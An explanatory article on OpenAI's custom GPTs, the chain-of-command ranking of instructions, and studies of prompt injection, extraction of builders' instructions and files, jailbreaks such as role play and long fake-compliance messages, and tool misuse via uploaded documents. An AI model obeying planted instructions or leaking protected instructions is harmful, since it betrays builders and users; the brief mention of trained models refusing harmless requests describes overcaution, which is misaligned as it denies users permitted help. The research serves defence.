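# OpenAI's custom GPTs and the governance of third-party AI assistants

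## What a custom GPT is

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that someone has set up for one purpose. The creator gives it a name, writes instructions for it, and can upload reference files and switch on tools, all without programming. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPTs* (2023), gave mostly domestic examples, such as learning the rules of a board game, teaching children maths and designing stickers. OpenAI also named the drug maker Amgen, the consultancy Bain and the payments firm Square as early customers with GPTs for internal use, for jobs such as drafting marketing material and helping support staff answer customers.

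A custom GPT is a configuration applied to one of OpenAI's models, and any number of GPTs can use the same model. The short name "GPT" can be confusing because OpenAI also uses it for the models themselves, such as GPT-4o and GPT-6.

For governance, the division of labour matters most. OpenAI runs the model and hosts the assistant, while an outsider decides what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The person who uses it may know almost nothing about that outsider. Two months after the announcement, users had made over 3 million GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement of custom GPTs for 11 December 2026 and is moving their makers to a successor called plugins, which outsiders can also build.

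### Models, prompts and tool calls

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. During training, a computer runs through an enormous collection of writing and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and carry out requests. ChatGPT lets people use such a model through a chat window. Each time the user sends a message, the software passes the conversation so far to the model, which produces the next reply.

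Apart from its training, the model has only this incoming text to work from, so anyone who can add text at the front can change the replies. Suppose a town library wants an assistant for its visitors. It writes a paragraph telling the model to answer questions about the library, keep the answers short, and send people to the front desk for anything else. The software places that paragraph ahead of whatever a visitor types, so when someone asks about Sunday opening hours, the model receives the library's paragraph and the question together. Developers call text in this position a system prompt, and OpenAI's editor for GPTs calls it the instructions. Before GPTs existed, many heavy users of ChatGPT kept lists of prompts and pasted them in at the start of a chat, as OpenAI noted at the launch. A GPT does the pasting for them. If the library's paragraph and a visitor's request conflict, the outcome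 depends on how OpenAI has trained the model to rank instructions from different people.

A tool call lets the model use something other than text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that a language model on its own can only emit text, and another process has to act on that text. The software includes in the model's input a description of each available tool and how to use it. When a question calls for a tool, the model produces a short structured request, with the tool's name and the details filled in, instead of an answer. The software sends the request to the relevant service and adds the response to the conversation, and the model then uses that response to answer. For example, if a visitor asks the library's assistant whether a novel is on the shelf, the model writes a request for a catalogue search, and ordinary software does the searching.

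### The parts of a GPT

The person or organisation that configures a GPT is its builder. According to OpenAI's help page *Creating and editing GPTs*, a builder can either describe the assistant in conversation and let ChatGPT draft the configuration, or fill in the fields directly.

Users see some of the fields. The name and description appear in search results and store listings, and the conversation starters are sample questions that appear when a user opens the GPT, such as "How do I renew a book?" The builder writes all of these, and they are most of what a new user has to judge the assistant by before typing anything.

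Builders control a custom GPT mainly through its instructions, which apply to every conversation and are not normally visible to users. OpenAI advises builders to say what the GPT should do rather than write long lists of prohibitions, to break longer procedures into explicit steps, and to include examples of acceptable and unacceptable output where a definition matters.

Knowledge files are documents the GPT can consult when it answers, such as a staff handbook or a product guide. A builder can attach up to 20 of them, each as large as 512 MB. OpenAI advises builders to put rules in the instructions rather than in these files. The library would upload its borrowing policy as a knowledge file and write "never give legal advice about fines" in the instructions.

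Capabilities are tools that OpenAI supplies and the builder switches on. They include web search, image generation, Canvas (a drafting space for longer documents), and a tool that runs calculations and draws charts.

The builder can connect a GPT to anything else through apps or actions. An app is a ready-made link to an outside service, usually one where the user already has an account and authorises the connection. An action is a link that the builder defines. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* explains that the builder supplies a machine-readable description of the service (which server to call, which requests it accepts, and what details each request needs) and chooses whether the GPT identifies itself with a secret key, through the user's own sign-in, or not at all. The library would need an action to search its own catalogue, while a GPT that searches a user's Google Drive could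 use an app. A GPT cannot use apps and actions at the same time.

The builder can also recommend a model, though users who have a choice of models may pick another. OpenAI's main help page on GPTs, *GPTs in ChatGPT*, states that a GPT uses neither a user's saved memories nor earlier conversations, so each chat starts from the builder's configuration alone. The exception is when a user calls a GPT into an existing ordinary ChatGPT conversation, which the GPT then takes over and uses as context.

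### How this differs from retraining and from the API

The software supplies the builder's instructions and uploaded files to the model as text at the time of the conversation. This does not change the model's weights, so deleting a file leaves the model exactly as it was. Uploading files is easily mistaken for "training" a GPT, but in the technical sense, retraining or fine-tuning a model means running further training on new examples, which changes its weights.

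A custom GPT is separate from the model it runs on. When OpenAI withdraws a model from ChatGPT, it moves the GPTs that ran on it to a similar current model. It withdrew several models on 13 February 2026, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A GPT can therefore start behaving somewhat differently even if its builder hasn't changed it. This helps governance because an improvement to the model's safety training reaches every GPT at once, but it also makes governance harder because a builder may have carefully tested an assistant last year on a model that is no longer available.

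People also confuse GPTs with products built through OpenAI's API, the programming interface that lets other companies' software send text to a model and get a reply. A shop that wants a chatbot on its own website uses the API, because GPTs work only inside ChatGPT and, according to OpenAI, can't be used to embed it elsewhere. The shop writes and runs the software around the model, so it receives customers' messages before OpenAI does and can keep them. Conversations with a GPT take place on OpenAI's own site, so the messages don't go through the builder first.

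### The four parties

That leaves four parties to a conversation with a GPT, each with a different view of it.

OpenAI, the platform, holds the configuration and the conversations, runs the model, and sets the rules for what builders may share. The builder controls the instructions, files and tools and can change them later, but cannot view users' individual conversations with the GPT. The user sees the public description and the replies, decides what to type, and may be asked to approve sending information to an outside service. If the GPT has an app or an action, the outside service receives the relevant parts of what the user typed and decides what to do with them. OpenAI says it neither audits nor controls how such services use or store data.

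The rule about builders is firm, but it is narrower than it may sound to a user. The builder and the outside service can be the same organisation. When the library's GPT sends a search to the library's own catalogue, the library receives the search, though it still cannot open the conversation. The rule also applies only to builders. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, which are areas of ChatGPT managed by an employer, school or other organisation, OpenAI makes conversations with GPTs available through its Compliance Platform, a service that organisations use for oversight. An employer may therefore be able to read what an employee tells a GPT at work, even though the colleague who built the GPT cannot.

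### Prompt injection

The model receives the instructions, passages from files, web pages, replies from outside services and the user's messages all as text. Prompt injection exploits this with text written to make the model obey someone other than the party it should.

In a harmless example, a visitor asks the library's GPT, which has web search switched on, to summarise a local baker's page about sourdough. For fun, the baker has added a line at the bottom telling any AI system to end its answer with a rhyme about bread. The visitor gets the summary and then a rhyme. The model treated a sentence on the page as an instruction, although neither the library nor the visitor had asked for a rhyme and the baker has no authority to give the assistant orders.

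Planted text that asks for a rhyme is harmless, but the same mechanism becomes serious when the text asks for something worse and the assistant has the tools to do it. OpenAI knew of the problem before it let outsiders connect anything to ChatGPT. In March 2023 it reported that its red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails or misuse information sent to them. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) still listed prompt injection among the kinds of misleading outside content that the company's safeguards were meant to "help" with, and that modest wording is appropriate.

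The planted text can come from a web page or from a user, who might type it to get a GPT to ignore or reveal its builder's instructions.

### From the 2023 plugins to the 2026 plugins

GPTs were OpenAI's second attempt at letting outsiders extend ChatGPT. The first, launched on 23 March 2023, was called plugins. These plugins connected ChatGPT to services such as Expedia, Instacart or Wolfram, and users chose which ones to enable when they started a conversation. Building one required a web service and a technical description of it, but a programmer could do this quickly. Simon Willison (2023), a software developer, had one running the day after the announcement. Developers could not use these plugins to define a whole assistant with its own purpose and reference files. GPTs, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, made this possible and kept the connections to outside services as "actions".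 Developers could reuse the description file from an existing plugin. OpenAI discontinued the 2023 plugins in April 2024, according to the online course provider Coursera.

When OpenAI launched GPTs, it expected to open a store for them later that month. The store did not open until 10 January 2024, the date given in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and at first only paying customers could use it. OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024), dated 13 May, announced more tools for people on the free plan. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT free just got a huge upgrade* quotes a 29 May message in which OpenAI said that all free users could now use GPTs.

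OpenAI changed direction again on 22 April 2026, when it introduced workspace agents, shared assistants for organisations that it described as "an evolution of GPTs". A GPT answers when somebody writes to it, whereas a workspace agent can also run on a schedule, work through a long task in the cloud while its users are away, and pick up requests from the office messaging service Slack. OpenAI said it would soon make it easy to convert GPTs into workspace agents. But on 11 September 2026 it announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs, and it offered a way to migrate them to plugins instead.

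These 2026 plugins share little with the 2023 kind except the name. OpenAI opened a directory for them on 9 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can contain skills (reusable written instructions for a task), apps, or both. The library's paragraph of instructions would become a skill, and its catalogue search would need an app. The change is bigger for users, who usually open a GPT themselves and can see its name at the top of the chat. An installed plugin becomes part of ordinary ChatGPT, which uses it automatically when a request seems relevant. A third party's instructions can therefore shape an answer without the user having picked them for that conversation.

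## How a builder's instructions steer the model

A third party's instructions reach the model as text, whether through a custom GPT or a 2026 plugin. The builder can write a rule but cannot force the model to follow it. For example, a maths teacher who builds a homework tutor for pupils of about fourteen can instruct it to give hints but never final answers, but it may still give a final answer.

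### From the builder's form to the reply

Whether the teacher fills in the form herself or has ChatGPT draft the configuration, she ends up with written instructions. The model will receive these instructions but not any conversation that produced them, so she should read a draft closely. Following OpenAI's advice to spell out steps, she writes that when a pupil asks for the answer, the tutor should ask what the pupil has tried and then give one hint. She adds examples of a good hint and one that gives too much away.

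When a pupil types a message, OpenAI's software assembles the text the model works from. The 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives the general format, in which a conversation is a list of messages, each labelled with its source (OpenAI, 2025). A "system" message comes from OpenAI and a "developer" message from whoever built the application. "User" messages hold what the person typed, "assistant" messages hold the model's earlier replies, and "tool" messages hold results from programs such as a web search. Many people, including many researchers, call the builder's text the system prompt, but the Spec reserves "system" for text from OpenAI.

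The tutor's input therefore contains OpenAI's own rules, the teacher's instructions, a description of each available tool, any relevant passages from her knowledge files, and the chat so far, including the pupil's latest message. The model predicts a reply from all of this. After each tool call, the software adds the result to the input and runs the model again, until the model marks its turn as finished. When a chat grows too long for the model, ChatGPT drops part of the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant messages, so the pupil's first problem may no longer be in the input late in a long session.

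The teacher's rule works by changing what the model is likely to write next. After a line forbidding final answers, a hint becomes much more probable than a worked solution. But the pupil's message is part of the same input and shifts the probabilities too, and nothing compares the finished reply with the teacher's rule unless someone adds a separate check. The labels help somewhat because the software attaches them, so a pupil who pretends to be OpenAI still sends a message labelled "user". How much that label affects the reply depends on the model's training.

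Ordinary software can avoid much of this trouble by keeping commands and data apart. That is harder with a language model because the same sentence can be either. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that a tool returns to an office assistant, which the assistant may need to act on or only read, depending on the rest of the conversation. Similarly, "show all your working" on a maths worksheet is part of the homework, but it becomes an instruction to the tutor if the pupil asks for help meeting the worksheet's requirements.

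### The chain of command

The Spec ranks sources of instructions in what OpenAI calls the chain of command, listed below from highest authority to lowest.

| Level | Where the text comes from | Example for the homework tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules in the Spec | Don't reproduce a copyrighted novel |
| System | OpenAI's rules for particular products or users, and its system messages | Rules that depend on the user's age |
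| Developer | The builder's instructions | "Never give the final answer" |
| User | The pupil's messages | "Explain it in Spanish" |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override | The usual tone and length of a reply |
| No authority | Files, web pages, tool results, quoted text and the model's earlier replies | A command printed on a worksheet |

OpenAI cites the builders of custom GPTs as an example of developers within ChatGPT, so their instructions rank above the user's and below OpenAI's root and system rules. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. A higher-ranking instruction overrides a lower-ranking one that conflicts with its wording or evident intent.

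Older descriptions of the Spec call the top level "Platform". OpenAI renamed it in September 2025 and placed it above the system level, which had the same authority until then, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since October 2025, most recently on 18 August 2026, and its notes on those revisions mention no change to the order of the levels.

OpenAI tries to limit the number of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes these rules as mostly prohibitions, alongside a larger set of defaults that developers and users can change. The Spec justifies giving developers so much room on commercial grounds. OpenAI trusts that those who "impose overly restrictive rules on end users will be less competitive". This argument is reasonable for a shopping assistant, which an annoyed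 customer can abandon, but weaker for a pupil whose teacher chose the tutor or a worker whose employer chose the assistant.

OpenAI promises in the Spec that no customisation of ChatGPT or its other consumer products will override principles above the guideline level. But the Spec also allows developers to explicitly override user-level defaults, which include objectivity. A custom GPT is both a customised ChatGPT and a developer's product, so it isn't obvious which passage should take precedence.

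Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI project to train models to keep the order, express the ranking as a calculation. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies. Take the sources in order (system, developer, user, tool), and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of source i. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that overlap contains at least one reply;
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

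Each source of instructions can narrow the set of acceptable replies but can never empty it. The teacher's rule removes every reply that contains a final answer. If a pupil asks for Spanish, the set narrows further, to hints in Spanish. If a pupil asks for the answer, no remaining reply meets the request, so the set stays as it was. The formula is a simplification. If it treats a request for the answer in Spanish as a single constraint, it discards the request for Spanish too. Under the Spec, the model filters each instruction separately, so the pupil should get a hint in Spanish.

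### The homework tutor in practice

The Spec includes an example with a tutor very like this one. A pupil tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve a maths problem about a rectangular garden. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the tutor offers to work through the problem together and asks the pupil for an equation. The Spec treats a reply that starts solving the problem outright as a violation.

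A real pupil might ask a subtler question, such as "Is it 5 by 8?" The pupil already has the right answer, so a tutor that confirms it has arguably not revealed anything. The teacher's rule doesn't settle whether the tutor should confirm it, so the model has to go by her likely purpose. She could help by adding that the tutor should confirm an answer only after the pupil has shown the working. The model may also have to go by her purpose when a pupil asks for football scores, since her instructions may not mention football. In another of the Spec's examples, a recipe app's assistant turns down a request for sports news because it goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions.

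Suppose the pupil uploads a worksheet, and someone has added an instruction at the bottom for AI tools to provide complete solutions. File attachments have no authority by default, so the tutor should treat the instruction as part of the worksheet's content and keep giving hints. The pupil can give the worksheet some authority, for instance by asking the tutor to follow its rounding rules. But pupils can't give it more authority than they have, so a pupil could not override the teacher by telling the tutor to obey everything on the page. The same applies to web pages and replies from outside services.

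Pasted text is harder to handle. If the pupil copies the worksheet into the chat, the planted line arrives under the "user" label with the pupil's own words around it, and the model has to infer where the copied material begins and ends. Under the Spec, the model should make its best effort and ask the user before acting if a mistake could do lasting damage. The rule on attachments seems to cover the teacher's own knowledge files too, which would be a good reason for OpenAI's advice to keep rules out of them.

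The teacher's own instructions can conflict with OpenAI's rules. She might tell the tutor to print the full text of any assigned novel on request. Respect for creators' rights is a root rule, so if the novel is in copyright, the tutor should decline and offer a summary or a discussion of its themes.

A conflict can also arise by accident. A builder might tell a tutoring GPT to discuss only algebra, and a pupil might then write that they want to hurt themselves. OpenAI promises that people using ChatGPT will have easy access to safety-critical information. According to its release notes, in December 2025 it also added principles for users under 18, under which the model should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. The tutor should set aside the algebra restriction and respond to the pupil.

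### How models learn the order

Models did not always rank instructions this way. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI argued that prompt injection, extraction and many other attacks worked because models often gave the application's instructions the same priority as text from users and strangers. They compared this to a computer on which anyone's code runs with full control of the machine. Operating systems prevent this by enforcing privileges, but the researchers had to teach a model to respect privileges by training it on examples.

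Some of the examples showed when to follow a lower-ranking instruction. The researchers started with a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, had a model split it into parts, and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to reply as if the whole request had come from the top level. They called this method context synthesis. In the tutor's case, the teacher's message might ask for hints and the pupil's for Spanish, and the model would be trained to give a hint in Spanish.

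For instructions that conflicted with higher-ranking text, or had nothing to do with it, the researchers used the opposite method, context ignorance, which trains the model to reply as if it had never received the offending instruction. To produce such replies for tasks like summarising a text, they temporarily added a firm order to treat any commands in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to discard the cases in which a planted command had worked anyway, then trained the model on the rest without the extra order. For web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections and rewarded it when it confused the first.

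The researchers applied all this to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Defence against extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%. They had left jailbreaks out of the training data, so the model had learned something broader than known tricks. The trained model also refused or ignored some harmless requests. Training has to teach a model when to comply as well as when to resist, because a model that never followed users' instructions would be immune to injection from them but useless.

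Newer methods rely more on automatic scoring. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and learns from the scores they receive. They kept the tasks easy, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in a certain format, so that a failure would reflect poor priorities rather than a lack of ability. A short program scored each reply. An attacking model repeatedly tried to write a lower-ranking message that would make the target model break the rule, and the target model trained on the results. To stop it from refusing anything that mentioned a password, the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden. When they left these out, the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) automates more of the process, using small programs to write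 both the replies the model should prefer and the ones it should avoid.

### How well current models keep it

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, before and after training it further. One test closely resembles the homework tutor. The instructions contain the answer to a maths question, the user tries to extract it, and the model may give hints. The model scored 97% before the extra training and 99% after it when these instructions were in the developer message, which is where the Spec's scheme would put a GPT builder's text.

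The trained model did less well on more varied conversations, which OpenAI had collected from people attacking its earlier models. When developer and user conflicted, GPT-5-Mini correctly put the developer first 83% of the time, and the training raised this to 95%. When OpenAI's own system message conflicted with the developer's, the model scored 86% both before and after training. The second result is more worrying for a platform that hosts third-party assistants, because on this test the training made the model no better at holding builders to the platform's rules.

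Repeated attempts can break a model that resists most single attacks. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on the project's simple tasks, let them refine their attempts, and offered bonus pools that usually came to $510 for each combination of model and task type. Only 1.5% of attempts against the original GPT-5-Mini succeeded, but the attackers made about 33 attempts per task and broke 36.2% of the tasks. After the training they broke 11.7%, even though they made about 52 attempts per task. When the model also reviewed its own replies for violations, the figure fell to 7.1%. A teacher who tries only a few awkward questions in the preview could therefore easily miss a weakness that persistent students would find.

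An automated attacker that the researchers trained against the improved model also got steadily better at breaking it. The improvement lowered the model's score on a measure of users' preferences for its style from 0.46 to 0.40.

Models also fail in ordinary use. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations that covered the text-only parts of the Spec without deliberate trickery. (This is Alan Guo, not Chuan Guo, who led the training project.) In one conversation, the developer's message tells the assistant always to reply with a single haiku, and a user politely asks for three to choose from. To comply, the model must still reply with just one. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

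GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, GPT-5.3 Instant in 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the rise comes from judging older models by rules OpenAI wrote after training them. The figures also cover everything in the Spec, including honesty and style, and give every prompt equal weight. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The scores are more useful for comparing models.

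Results from other developers' models show that training strongly affects which instructions a model follows. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions. Some favoured the system instruction, some favoured the user instruction, and for others it made no difference which instruction was labelled system or user. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, followed the system instruction in only about 13% of conflicts. The researchers could detect inside the model which instruction it was going to follow, and they raised that figure to 53% by adjusting its internal activity. The conflicts concerned formatting, wording and style, and the adjustment was tested on one model and four conflicts, so the result may not carry over to safety rules.

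Evidence on closed models from OpenAI and other companies also goes out of date quickly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls these models' control over conflicting instructions brittle, but cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has released newer models since the March 2026 tests, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Evidence on tool use is weak too. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that an earlier test, IHEval, supplies ready-made tool results instead of having the model choose and run tools. Good scores on such a test are limited evidence about a GPT that can send requests to outside services.

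OpenAI doesn't claim that its models follow the Spec perfectly. It usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, so current models may not yet match it. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can't cover every situation, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can produce a model that gives the right replies for reasons that don't hold in new situations.

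### When the platform changes the model

A model's priorities and habits come from training, so the same instructions can have different effects on different models. Builders had little choice about changing models when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it in custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPTs that had used GPT-4o moved to the closest equivalent among GPT-5.3 Instant and the GPT-5.4 models. GPT-5.4 Thinking came out only on 5 March, so some GPTs may have changed models twice within weeks.

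On the compliance test, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 12 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. If that difference carried over to the homework tutor, the tutor would follow its no-answers rule more reliably after the switch, without any work from the teacher, but pupils might like it less. OpenAI (2026) had already withdrawn GPT-4o once and brought it back, partly because some paying users preferred its conversational style and warmth. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and OpenAI said it had used the feedback to improve the personality of later models. A builder who had relied on GPT-4o's manner would still have to test the replacement.

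A workaround for one model can also cause problems in a later one. Suppose the old model kept giving answers away, and the teacher responded by repeating her rule several times. Guo and colleagues tested a related technique, in which the software repeats the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking one. It made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. Once the model had learned to prioritise higher-ranking instructions better, such extra defences reduced its capability more and helped less, and some made it less robust. The teacher's repetitions might likewise make a stricter model so cautious that it won't even confirm a correct answer.

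A change of model can affect tools too. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, it removed the Canvas drafting space from that model and from GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to its release notes. After the GPT-5.6 rollout, a user on OpenAI's community forum reported that a GPT no longer reused data from an action on the user's next turn (*Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response*, 2026). This is one person's report, but a builder who checks only the first reply might miss this kind of fault.

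The builder's remedies are limited. A builder can restore last year's instructions from version history, but not last year's model. A teacher who builds a GPT may need to test it on several models, because pupils who can choose a model may not use the one she recommends. She also needs a plan that allows editing. After cancelling a subscription, people can keep using the GPTs they made, but they may lose the ability to change them. A GPT can therefore go on answering users on a new model when its builder can no longer adjust it.

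## Whether builders can keep instructions and files secret

The maths teacher might upload an answer key that the tutor needs for checking pupils' working but that pupils shouldn't see. Builders who have spent weeks refining their instructions may want to hide those too, especially from competitors. Researchers use the term "extraction" for getting an assistant to reveal its instructions or knowledge files. In their tests since November 2023, extraction has usually worked on custom GPTs, often with a single request.

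### How a GPT uses its files

A knowledge file is often too long to include in full in the model's input. The software usually splits the document into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a pupil asks about a problem, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and adds their text to the model's input before the model answers.

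Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, recorded the messages that passed between OpenAI's servers and a user's browser during conversations with 1,466 GPTs. The search tool returned text from about 55% of the knowledge files. It appeared to start with the smallest files and stop after roughly 100,000 tokens in total. Tokens are the words and word fragments that models process. The tool skipped images, videos and zip archives.

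A GPT can also open its files with the code tool, which runs calculations and draws charts. If the builder has switched the tool on, OpenAI places the files in a sandbox, a temporary computing environment, and the model writes short programs to read them there. This works better for a spreadsheet of marks, where a teacher may want the average of a whole column.

The model can repeat the text however it arrives. The builder can only ask for secrecy in the instructions, and the model may break that rule just as it may break the teacher's rule against final answers. The instructions are equally exposed because they are also part of the model's input. The code tool adds another risk because a program can give the user a complete file, including parts that the search tool would never have returned.

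### Tests on instructions

Within weeks of the launch, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 made by other builders for *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, making up to three attempts on each. They got the instructions of all but six, and none of those six had the code tool. They also tried to get the files of 24 GPTs and succeeded every time, with or without the code tool.

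Shortly before the store opened, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined a wider range of threats in *Opening A Pandora's Box*. They used STRIDE, a checklist that security engineers use to look for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They considered cases where the builder, the user or both were malicious, and listed 26 possible attacks on GPTs, which then ran on GPT-4. They got 19 of the attacks to work fully or in part. They give no success rates, so their work is evidence of what attackers could do, but not of how often they would succeed.

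Extraction is a form of information disclosure, and Tao and colleagues traced part of the problem to OpenAI's decision to keep the builder's files and the user's files in the same sandbox. A user could therefore read the builder's documents, and a malicious builder could write instructions that made the GPT copy the user's. The researchers recommended that OpenAI separate the two sets of files.

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei and Xue, 2025) reports the largest test. The researchers sorted a list of 100,000 GPTs into three groups by number of conversations and sampled 10,000 from them. Plain requests for the instructions worked on 9,515. The researchers then disguised their requests as some other task, refining some by hand, and got the instructions of another 378. For the remaining 107, they tried longer conversations about what each GPT did and how, and reconstructed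 rough equivalents of the instructions for 54.

Models sometimes invent text, and the researchers had no original instructions to compare with what they extracted. One check was to repeat the attack on 500 GPTs, where about 80% of the results agreed closely between attempts. They also built copies of 50 GPTs from extracted instructions and asked the copies and the originals the same questions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, a copy's answer scored 0.814 against the original's, while two answers from the same original scored 0.825. The extracted text was evidently close to the original instructions and good enough to clone an assistant.

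*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) found that GPTs leaked their instructions at similar rates across categories, from 88.5% for image-making GPTs to 95.3% for programming GPTs. It also ranked GPTs by a popularity score that combined conversations, ratings and reviews. In some categories at least 95% of the least popular GPTs leaked, but the most popular ones were vulnerable too.

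Ogundoyin and colleagues also ran six tests that tried to get forbidden content from the same GPTs. Role play worked on 96.5% of them, a request for a phishing email on 91.2%, and a request for malicious code on 69.5%. An old trick that tells the model to adopt an unrestricted personality worked on only 6%. Only 20 GPTs in the store's seven main categories resisted all seven tests. The researchers then tried the same requests on eight uncustomised OpenAI models, and none wrote the phishing email. A builder's configuration may therefore weaken a model's safety training. The comparison is less useful for extracting instructions because plain ChatGPT has no builder's instructions to reveal.

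Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, tested the top-ranked GPTs in each part of the store (96, judging by the percentages). One basic request worked on about four in five. They tried 12 other types of attack on the 19 that refused. The best-known attacks, which tell the model to ignore its rules or play an unrestricted character, failed every time. The most effective, which fills a very long message with invented examples of compliance, worked on 16 of the 19. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI has trained its models on the older attacks, which would explain why those fail while newer ones succeed.

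| Study | GPTs tested | Date and model | Share that revealed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 216 | November 2023; GPT-4 | 97.2% |
| Wei and Xue | 10,000 | July to October 2024; model not named | 98.8% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,650, from a dataset of 14,904 | Published May 2025; GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, according to the GPTs that answered | 92.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | 96 | Published December 2025; GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 80.2% after one basic request, at least 96.9% after further attacks |

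The 80.2% does not show progress since 2023, because the researchers chose their GPTs differently and made different numbers of attempts. The gap also almost disappears when the later attacks are included.

### Tests on files

Shen and colleagues focused on files. Using store data from July 2024, they found that 24% of 651,022 GPTs had at least one file, with an average of four each. They identified five ways that information about those files leaked.

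Three of the routes required no persuasion, because OpenAI's servers sent the browser more data than it displayed. The store's listing data included the number and type of a GPT's files. A message at the start of each conversation included their names and sizes. The search tool's results, including the text of the files it had consulted, also passed through the browser, where a technically minded user could read them. Yu and colleagues had reported a similar exposure of file names in 2023, and OpenAI had fixed that one.

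Users could also ask the GPT about its files, but this was the least reliable method because some GPTs left files out and others listed files that didn't exist. When the researchers compared the file names in the replies with the real ones, accuracy was 84% for GPTs with the code tool and 65% for those without it.

The fifth route, the code tool, exposed the original files. OpenAI had set permissions so that only the builder could download them, but the researchers got round this restriction and downloaded originals from 284 of 296 GPTs with the code tool switched on and from none of 154 with it switched off. Of the 12 failures, six were due to faulty configurations and six to instructions that told the GPT not to share its files. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI, which acknowledged it.

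Wu and colleagues found files still exposed in 2025. Only five of the top-ranked GPTs they studied had files, 24 in total, and the researchers obtained details of every file. They also obtained details of all 40 builder-defined tools they tested. Another builder could use these details to copy a GPT's connections to outside services as well as its wording.

### Users who misuse the tools

A user who can get around a builder's secrecy rules may be able to get around other rules too. Wu and colleagues tried to make GPTs use their built-in tools in ways that broke OpenAI's restrictions. They made three attempts at each test and counted it as a success if, in at least one, the image generator produced a violent picture, the code tool listed system files outside its permitted area, or the web browser found and summarised adult content.

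Typing the request into the chat worked in about 40% of cases. When the researchers put the request in a document, uploaded it and told the GPT to follow it, the rate rose to 95%. When they put it in another program that ChatGPT could read on the user's computer, the rate was 92%. The Model Spec gives such text no more authority than the user who points to it, so neither change should have helped. The researchers attribute the difference to the models having weaker defences against commands that arrive through files and tools than against commands that users type.

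For builders, this adds to the difficulty Tao and colleagues noticed in the sandbox. Wu and colleagues found that users' uploads still went into the same folder as the builder's knowledge files. A GPT that searches that folder for the teacher's answer key may also find a document in which a pupil has written new rules.

### Defences

#### Refusal text

Most builders who try to protect a GPT add a few lines telling it to keep its instructions private. Wei and Xue found such lines in 2,157 of the 10,000 GPTs they studied. Plain requests still revealed the instructions of 77.5% of these, and only 2.5% resisted every attempt, including attempts to reconstruct the instructions.

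The weakest protective texts only declared the instructions confidential. Stronger ones were longer, gave examples of requests to refuse and supplied a standard reply, and some also told the GPT to refuse anything outside its subject. Even so, some GPTs answered requests that their instructions listed as forbidden. Wei and Xue suggest that this is partly due to chance. A model doesn't always pick the most probable next word, so a GPT that usually refuses will occasionally comply.

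Even a small chance of a leak is a serious problem for secrets because an attacker can keep asking. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per attempt, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. A tutor that gives away one final answer in fifty is still useful, but an answer key may spread through a school after a single leak.

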